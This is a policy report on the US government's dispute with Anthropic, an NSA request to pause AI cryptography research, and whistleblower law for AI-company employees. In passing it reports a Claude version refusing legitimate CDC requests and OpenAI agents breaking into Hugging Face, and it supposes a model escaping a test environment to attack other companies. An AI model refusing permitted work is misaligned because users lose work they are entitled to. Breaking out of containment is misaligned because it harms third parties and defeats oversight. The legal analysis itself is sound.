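| Notice to the company | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Mainly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by 2 votes to 1 |

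The two courts seem to have considered different speech. The D.C. Circuit considered Anthropic's general support for AI regulation, and found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a term it "deemed essential". In California, Judge Rita Lin considered what Anthropic had said about the dispute. The government had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused but said nothing about the dispute, and she ruled that it had not proved this.

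The government's best evidence is the order of events. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement and tied the threat to the contract, which suggests he wanted the clause more than Anthropic's silence. Lin answered that he made the threat only after the press had covered the dispute. She also noted that Anthropic's restrictions had not troubled the department for two years, during which it gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Hegseth's January policy weakens her second point, because it covered every AI supplier and would have brought the old restrictions into question anyway. Michael's memo is more damaging to the government, since it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for raising the company's risk level.

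The test gives different results for different measures. The Pentagon would probably have stopped buying Claude even if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. But a disagreement about military contracts doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to give up Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it for payroll. Those measures look like punishment, and Anthropic told the court that they could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

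Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit had a similar concern. It said that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the department can't keep using an old version forever.

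This concern has some basis, since in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government also conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it had refused openly, and a company planning sabotage would more likely have signed the contract and said nothing.

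Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a related argument in her dissent from the D.C. Circuit's decision, writing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The ruling would therefore give a company more protection for saying its model is unsafe for some use than for refusing to supply it for that use.

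On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling blocks the wider penalties.

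### The request to pause cryptography research

During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The administration then asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times account summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

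The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). That could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in one narrow field, so the accounts may be compatible.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, and they planned to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. They neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had asked them to pause.

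They did, however, cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who the day before had objected to slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond to a discovery. But she argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

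Her argument works well against the hope that a pause would stop China from finding the same weaknesses independently, but less well against another fear VandeHei reports, that China might steal the American companies' work. A pause would leave less to steal, but keeping the work in a small, well-guarded team would also reduce the risk of theft without giving up the research.

The available evidence suggests that the NSA made its request because it believed the companies. It would have had the same fear if its own mathematicians had made the discoveries, and it approached OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The White House also shared the joint statement, and intelligence director Jay Clayton praised the companies' cooperation. Still, the companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release. Pausing that work would leave them with fewer discoveries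 to report, much as a developer can be led to test less when reporting the results would hurt it.

VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without telling the public, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the government has handled the encryption problem well. But outsiders cannot apply the test to a model that was rejected in secret.

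### What the law protects

The retaliation rule protects speech, so a company that loses business only because it refused a contract term may have no claim. A company also has trouble winning if its model is dangerous, because the government can argue that it would have acted on the danger alone. Officials must show that they would have made the same decision without the speech, not just that they could have.

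Another protection comes from *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with the group because it supported gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if the accusation was true, she had violated the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Hegseth's order to military contractors resembles that case, except that he gave it openly. Lin relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument that business dealings can't raise a free speech issue.

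*Vullo* gives less protection against requests such as the NSA's. Officials are allowed to make requests and try to persuade, so a company would have to show that the request carried a threat and that its purpose was to suppress or punish speech. Habtoor Research reports that the June request to OpenAI came with a warning call from the Commerce Secretary, which would help to show a threat but not that he was trying to suppress OpenAI's views.

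The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence. A company making this challenge doesn't need to prove a bad motive. The law behind the California designation required Hegseth to determine that no milder measure was reasonably available, and Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures the department had considered. But the Act generally covers only final agency decisions, which usually excludes informal requests, and it doesn't apply to the president. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most export-control decisions from this kind of review.

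### Deference and secret evidence

Judges usually defer to the government on national security, partly because they know less about the risks and partly because a mistake could cost lives. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a conflict. In September the court held that the need for speed excused the lack of advance notice, and that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude.

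Judicial deference on security makes the *Mt. Healthy* rule easier for the government to satisfy. Once a company has shown that its speech played a part in the government's action, the government must prove it would have done the same thing without that speech. If a judge readily accepts that a security risk was serious enough to justify the action, the government has proved most of what it needs to. Secret evidence also helps the government, because a company can't rebut a document it hasn't seen, though a judge may be able to read it privately.

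Lin could examine the government's reasons closely because they were short and mostly public. Officials had also expressed their anger on social media. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, criticises both the weak security claims and the hostile posts, but the posts were very useful to Anthropic as evidence. An official who wanted to punish a company in future could leave less evidence by making no public statements, classifying the reasons and making the request by phone.

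A company can also weaken its own case by continuing to speak. In the April ruling, the D.C. Circuit said that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled", MeriTalk reported. The California court asked whether the government's actions would deter a person of ordinary firmness, a standard Anthropic could meet without having stopped speaking. The California approach makes more sense for warnings, because a company too afraid to speak is unlikely to bring a public lawsuit.

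### Whether companies have warned less

Frontier developers have kept warning the government. Anthropic disclosed Mythos's abilities less than six weeks after Trump and Hegseth acted against the company. In August, two months after the export-control order, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The companies that issued the cryptography warnings knew what had happened to Anthropic and could expect officials to be alarmed.

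These disclosures are good evidence that companies have not generally gone silent, but they don't show that the penalties had no effect. Anthropic made its April disclosure 12 days after Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, so it already had some protection. Since June, its agreement with Commerce has also required it to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and a company that reports because it agreed to may be no more willing to volunteer information.

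The court record contains some statements of fear. Trade associations for government contractors said their members worried that they could be treated similarly without prior findings or process. A group of 38 employees of major AI companies said the measures would chill professional debate about AI's risks. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. The associations and employees supported Anthropic's case, so they had reason to stress the harm. They were also mainly concerned with government contracts and public debate, and a company might avoid both while still telling the NSA about a dangerous ability.

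The penalties may have discouraged refusals more than warnings. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge. Nobody outside the negotiations can say what OpenAI would have insisted on if Anthropic had not been punished for refusing.

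Counting warnings can't settle the question, because the number of dangers is changing too. Suppose developers found 10 serious dangers last year and reported 8, then found 30 this year and reported 15. The number of warnings has nearly doubled, but the share of dangers reported has fallen from 80% to 50%. Outsiders can't see how many dangers went unreported, and often they can't see the reports either. The companies and the government, for example, kept the cryptography warnings private for months.

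Companies may also still report a danger, but later or more vaguely than they once would have. Detecting a delay requires knowing when the company made the discovery and when it told the government. OpenAI and Anthropic say they reported the cryptographic weaknesses promptly, but they have chosen not to publish the exact discovery dates. They may have good security reasons, but the public can't tell whether they reported the weaknesses the next day or after a month of discussions with lawyers.

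## Legal protection for employees who raise concerns

If a company reports a danger late or not at all, an employee may be the only person who can warn the government. American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so the employee's job may depend on whether a whistleblower law covers the warning. Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI companies, but some state laws and EU law help protect employees who give such warnings.

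### The elements of a protected disclosure

A protected disclosure is a warning for which the law forbids retaliation. It has five elements:

- the speaker, who may have to be a current employee, or may also be a former employee or a contractor;
- the subject, which may have to be a broken law or may also be a danger;
- the recipient, such as a manager, a regulator, a legislator or the public;
- the belief, meaning whether the speaker has to be right or only to have reasonable grounds;
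- the remedy, meaning what the speaker can recover after retaliation, and who has to prove what.

An engineer who has excellent evidence of a serious danger can still lose legal protection by telling the wrong person about it. Most laws do, though, protect an engineer who was wrong about the danger but had good reason to worry.

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so the rules of proof matter. Under several of the laws below, the employee only has to show that the warning was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Both rules are more favorable to the employee than the *Mt. Healthy* test.

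### Dangers that break no law

Congress has usually protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time, including in nuclear energy and airlines, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. AI employees have to rely on laws written for other purposes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, may protect staff of listed companies with AI products, but only if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules. An engineer who reported insecure test environments could perhaps use the Act if the company had told investors they were secure while knowing they weren't. If the company had told investors nothing, the Act probably wouldn't cover the report.

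California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers reports that an employer has broken any federal, state or local law. LawAI, a legal research group, calls it the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. But the employee must reasonably believe the company is breaking a law, and no general American law prohibits companies from building a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

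Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter in June 2024. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

Protecting only reports of illegal conduct gives employers a clearer standard, because they can look up what the law forbids, whereas people disagree about what is dangerous. If the law also protected reports of danger, a company might struggle to dismiss an underperforming researcher who had once called a model unsafe. But legislators usually write rules about an ability after a model has it, so a law limited to illegal conduct will miss new dangers.

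New safety duties would bring more employee warnings under existing legal protections. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the bill after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Congress required companies to contain their models securely, an employee who warned about a weak test environment would be reporting a violation of the law, and older laws such as California's already protect such reports.

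### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
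- a security weakness that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees, so judges have decades of experience with it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a case about a police chief who had warned of too few patrols, a federal appeals court told judges to consider how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how bad it would be. A researcher who says AI might one day escape human control would probably fail this test, but one who says a particular model can escape the test environment it will enter on Monday has a much better chance.

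Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill's words "to appropriately respond" would require an employee to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They want Congress to delete the words. They slightly overstate the burden, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the conduct qualifies. But the words also create a timing problem. An employee who tells a manager about a danger right after finding it is not yet reporting a failure to respond, because the company has had no chance to respond. Read literally, the bill protects that first conversation less well than a later complaint that the manager did nothing.

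Employees could report to a supervisor, to a colleague with authority to investigate or act, to the attorney general, to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", or to any member or committee of Congress. They would not have to raise the concern inside the company first. But the government bodies that know most about frontier models are the testing centre CAISSI and the NSA, and neither is a regulator in the ordinary sense. An employee could argue that CAISSI counts as a regulatory agency because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which does regulate. Reporting to a member of Congress would be safer, but the member would probably have less expertise.

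The bill leaves out many outside evaluators. Researchers at organisations like METR are employed by those organisations rather than by the AI company, and often work under an unpaid partnership with the company. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Their case is strong, because an evaluator may be the first to notice that a company has reported its test results selectively.

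An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a jury in federal court. A successful employee would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

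Gitau and colleagues list the bill's time limit as six years from the retaliation, or three from discovery of the facts. Those limits apply to a lawsuit, which an employee can bring only after complaining to the Labor Department. The bill takes its procedure for that complaint from an airline safety law, which allows 90 days. An employee who relied on the six-year limit and waited a year would probably be too late for both the complaint and the lawsuit. The airline law's procedure does let the department order reinstatement before the case is over.

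Double back pay would compensate an employee better than it would deter a company. An engineer who earns $400,000 a year and spends a year out of work would receive $800,000. At the $65 billion annual revenue rate reported for Anthropic in October, a company takes in that much in about six and a half minutes. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, which at the same rate would be up to $650 million. A fine that large would get a board's attention, but it might also make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a concern.

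### The defence-bill amendment

S. 1792 was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. On 24 June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792. They also say it extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

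The amendment was "ordered to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), which means senators could take it up later. The Senate Armed Services Committee had reported its own version of the defence bill eight days earlier, so the amendment came too late to be included in it. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing that version with the one the House had passed.

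On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text and described it as a product of those same two versions. This suggests that the full Senate never passed its own bill, so the amendment probably never got a vote. Negotiators can add provisions from elsewhere, but the committee's announcement does not mention whistleblowers, so the amendment's survival is unconfirmed. Its path through the Senate gives little reason to expect that it survived. If it did not, Congress could still pass S. 1792 itself, but that bill will lapse in early January.

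### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The draft Great American AI Act offers whistleblowers much the same remedies, including double back pay. But according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it protects employees and contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law". Someone who reported a danger that broke no such law would therefore not be protected.

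The draft would at least create more federal AI requirements whose violation employees could report. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers decisions about using models internally. If a company committed to secure test environments in its framework, an employee could report an insecure one as a violation, though the company could limit what employees can report by committing to less.

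For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not general laws. California's general whistleblower statute would remain in force, but the draft might override the employee protections in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, because they apply only to frontier developers. A safety researcher in San Francisco could therefore lose protection for reporting a catastrophic danger and gain it only for reporting a breach of federal law.

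The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. The omission is strange because the bill relies on companies to report incidents, and an employee may be the only person able to tell the government that a report is missing. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's first sponsors, had introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as the National Whistleblower Center notes, so he is unlikely to have overlooked the subject and may have preferred to keep it in a separate bill. The revision that Trahan announced in November would leave stronger state laws in force, which should at least preserve SB 53's provisions for employees.

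### California's SB 53

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers that involve no violation of law, but it covers only some employees and only very large dangers. The employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That plainly includes a member of a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not include an engineer who maintains the company's networks and notices a security hole in a test environment. Contractors are not covered.

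Under California law, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk, as in the FRONTIER Act, is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the standard in S. 1792, which also protects employees who report smaller dangers. They are right that the California threshold is poorly suited to early warnings, because an employee who has just found a flaw can often tell that it is serious but can rarely tell whether it would injure more than 50 people.

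Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with power to investigate. "Federal authority" easily includes CAISI and the NSA, so SB 53 is clearer than S. 1792 on this point. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' incident reports.

A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and send reports and its responses to its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. But anonymity offers little protection when a report draws on specialised knowledge. If only four engineers know how a test environment is built, the developer can narrow the author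 of a detailed report about it to those four.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the legislature's late amendments restricted who was eligible for these protections and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier versions of the bill had covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk.

"Illusion" is too strong a word, because SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a violation of the law's own safety rules, without requiring them to show a possible catastrophe. Those rules require a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. Because SB 53 is a state law, any employee in California can report a violation of it under section 1102.5, whatever their job. Contractors lost the most from the narrowing, along with employees outside the safety teams who see a danger that breaks no rule.

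### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general law protects employees who raise safety concerns better than California's does. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the conduct is legal. The law covers former employees and many individual contractors, and doesn't require that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. Employees can tell a supervisor or a public body, including an ordinary government agency. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to the government, unless the danger is imminent and serious.

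Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and name New York as the exception. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report, internally or to a government agency, what they believe in good faith is a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The Act generally excludes true independent contractors.

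Protection therefore depends partly on where someone works. If two engineers at the same company notice the same flaw, the one in New York may have protection while the one in San Francisco has none.

### European law

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. The directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, and people who work for a company's suppliers, so it would often cover an outside evaluator's staff.

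Like the older American laws, the directive protects only reports about breaches of law. But the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep those models secure, so many serious dangers would also be breaches. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The person reporting needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it.

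Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker can also go straight to the authorities. If the worker later suffers harm at work, the law presumes it was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online reporting tool that accepts reports in any official EU language and lets people stay anonymous while officials ask follow-up questions and send updates. Legal protection for reports about the AI Act began more than eight months later. Anonymity still matters now that the protection applies, especially for employees in California. They can use the tool, and the AI Act can apply to their employer if its models are on the EU market, but a European employment law will be hard to enforce against a dismissal in San Francisco. It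 will be easier to enforce for an employee in Dublin, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have offices.

### One warning under each law

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company learns on Friday that a test environment has a route to the internet. On Monday the company will use that environment to test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks with the usual safeguards off. The engineer reasonably believes that the model could get out and attack other companies, but nobody has been hurt so far.

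| Law | Telling a manager | Telling a regulator | Telling an outside evaluator | Telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Protected if the engineer reasonably suspects illegality | Same | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Protected if the engineer has a safety role and fears a catastrophe or a breach of SB 53 | Same, for the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
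| New York | Protected | Protected, normally after trying to tell the company | No | No |
| Illinois | Protected | Protected | Possibly | No |
| S. 1792, if Congress passed it | Probably protected | Probably protected | No | No |
| EU directive | Protected if the plan probably breaches the AI Act | Same | Only if the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel | Only under strict conditions |

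In California, the engineer's best first step may be to read the company's published safety framework. If the company promises there to run such tests in isolation, the plan for Monday may breach SB 53, and section 1102.5 then protects a report regardless of the engineer's job. Without such a promise, the engineer is protected only if they have a safety role and a reason to fear a catastrophe. A model that can break into one company might also be able to shut down a hospital network, but the engineer would need some evidence of that. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the same question about the company's promises would arise in federal law.

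Under S. 1792, the engineer should probably tell the manager and wait for an answer, though a weekend leaves little time for this. If the manager says the test will go ahead anyway, the engineer can report a failure to respond. But the company could say it had responded by turning on monitoring, as OpenAI had done before its agents reached Hugging Face.

European protection depends on whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, which is disputed. The Act excludes much research and testing before a model goes on the market, but its duties on systemic risk extend to risks that arise during development. The engineer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applies. Using the company's official reporting channel as well as speaking to the manager would be wise, since the channel creates a dated record.

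Telling an outside evaluator about a concern is the riskiest of the options that may look safe, because almost none of these laws lists evaluators as recipients. The company may still have invited the evaluator in and told staff to cooperate. Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI concerns this kind of contact. Illinois may be an exception, because its law covers disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, provided the supervisor makes the employer aware of the disclosure. European companies may hire an outside organisation to run their internal reporting channel, so an AI company there could give an evaluator that job.

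None of the American laws in the table protects the engineer who goes to a journalist. The EU directive protects the engineer if the authorities have not acted in time on the engineer's report, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing. A dangerous test on Monday morning might count as an imminent danger, but the engineer would be relying on a national court to agree afterwards.

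### Contracts, shares and trade secrets

Many employees never find out whether a law protects them, because they keep quiet after signing agreements with their company. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal the company's information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticize the company, even if they reveal nothing secret. The 2024 open letter said that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

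Refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement can cost an employee a large amount in company shares. Sayidali and colleagues describe how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned) when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Unvested shares, which an employee receives only by staying, are harder to protect. Suppose the engineer who earns $400,000 also has $3 million in shares that will vest over the next three years. Double back pay for a year is worth $800,000, so the engineer could win the case and still lose money if the court ignored the shares. S. 1792's compensation for losses might cover them, but Gitau and colleagues say case law on unvested equity is unsettled and want the bill to name equity explicitly. They also want it to cover threats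 to an employee's immigration status. A foreign engineer on an H-1B visa generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, much less time than a lawsuit takes.

S. 1792 would stop a contract from waiving an employee's rights, but it would not clearly forbid a company to write a contract that appears to. A worker who can't afford a lawyer may believe that such a contract has waived their rights. Gitau and colleagues propose copying Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Similarly, SB 53 already forbids a frontier developer to adopt a rule or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. It also requires the developer to tell those employees about their rights.

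A company can also sue a former employee for revealing trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law therefore falls outside the immunity. S. 1792 would not expressly close this gap. It forbids discrimination in the terms of employment or "post-employment", and it is unclear whether a court would treat a trade-secrets lawsuit as discrimination. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", so a company could argue that an employee who copied secret files had acted unlawfully.

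EU law addresses this question more fully. A person whose report meets the conditions of the EU's whistleblower directive is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach of law. They can still be liable for a separate crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account to get the evidence.

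### The companies' interest in secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep secret any information that would help attackers, thieves or rivals. Employees may also be wrong about a danger, and a false alarm in the press is hard to take back.

These reasons are weakest against confidential reports to the government. Companies already share such information with officials when it suits them, and California exempts both covered employees' reports under SB 53 and companies' own incident reports from its public records law. Officials can leak or lose information, but an employee can usually explain a danger without handing over weights or code. The engineer in the example might need only a page to show that a test environment has a route to the internet. Legislators could add the EU's necessity condition to American law, which would protect an employee who sent a regulator the relevant page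 but not one who sent the whole code base. Some of these reports would also help a company keep its secrets, since S. 1792 specifically protects warnings about weaknesses that could let someone steal its technology.

Whether to protect what employees tell evaluators is a harder question. The company has chosen the evaluators and usually bound them to confidentiality, so speaking candidly to them puts few secrets at risk. But companies admit evaluators voluntarily, and might admit fewer if they could never discipline an employee for anything said to an evaluator. A reasonable compromise would protect employees who give an evaluator information about a danger the company has already asked it to assess, but not employees who pass on unrelated business plans.

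Companies have a stronger interest in preventing public disclosure than any other kind of report. Gitau and colleagues would still protect public disclosure where other reports have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. This is close to the European rule. Some such exception is necessary, because otherwise a company and a passive regulator could keep a danger secret indefinitely. But the exception should not cover instructions for causing harm. An employee can tell a newspaper that a company is about to run a dangerous model in a test environment that won't contain it, without explaining how the model could escape.

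## What has happened to AI employees who spoke up, and whether protection works

AI employees who have gone public with warnings have so far relied less on whistleblower laws than on press coverage, their own savings or resigning. The known cases are few and aren't a fair sample, because employees who report a problem and see it fixed quickly don't make the news, and neither do those who decide to say nothing.

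### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

The exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign became a public scandal in May 2024, when Vox published its terms. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause that allowed it. Vox then found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI this power, though he may have signed them without noticing the provision. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

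The clause could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never used it, because departing employees couldn't know whether it would. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. The company replied that its policies protected employees' right to do so.

The "Right to Warn" letter came out in June 2024, between these two events. Six of its 13 signatories were anonymous, including all of those who still worked at OpenAI. The text, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces, asked AI companies for four commitments:

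- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI answered that it agreed debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

Another dispute that spring was over what a researcher may show to outsiders. OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April. By his account, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses, he had sent board members a memo about weak security, and the company later dismissed him for sharing a safety-planning document with three outside researchers for comments. He said he had taken out the sensitive parts. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal. Both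 sides agreed that he had shared a document but disagreed about whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have minded if someone else had shared it.

### The executive dismissed in January 2026

Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies it.

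Sayidali and colleagues present the dismissal as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, but also write that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. They are right that retaliation would be hard to prove, but that also makes the case poor evidence of a pattern. Outsiders can't tell from the closed file whether the discrimination complaint was genuine or a pretext, because OpenAI would keep the file closed if it was a pretext and would also have good reason to do so to protect someone who made a genuine complaint.

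### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. The resignation letter he posted online drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that members of Congress called for new rules the same week.

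On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI companies follow the start-up habit of moving fast and fixing things later. Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined him in describing a reckless culture, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

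Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that probes its models for dangers, to the New York City Council hearing (Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026)). Graham and the representatives of OpenAI, Google and Meta told the council that their companies were focused on safety, and some were open to its proposals. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already conceded part of Coxon's case a few days after the resignation, when he said that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time well (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)). Amodei and Coxon therefore agreed that the industry should slow down, but Coxon's charge of recklessness remained in dispute.

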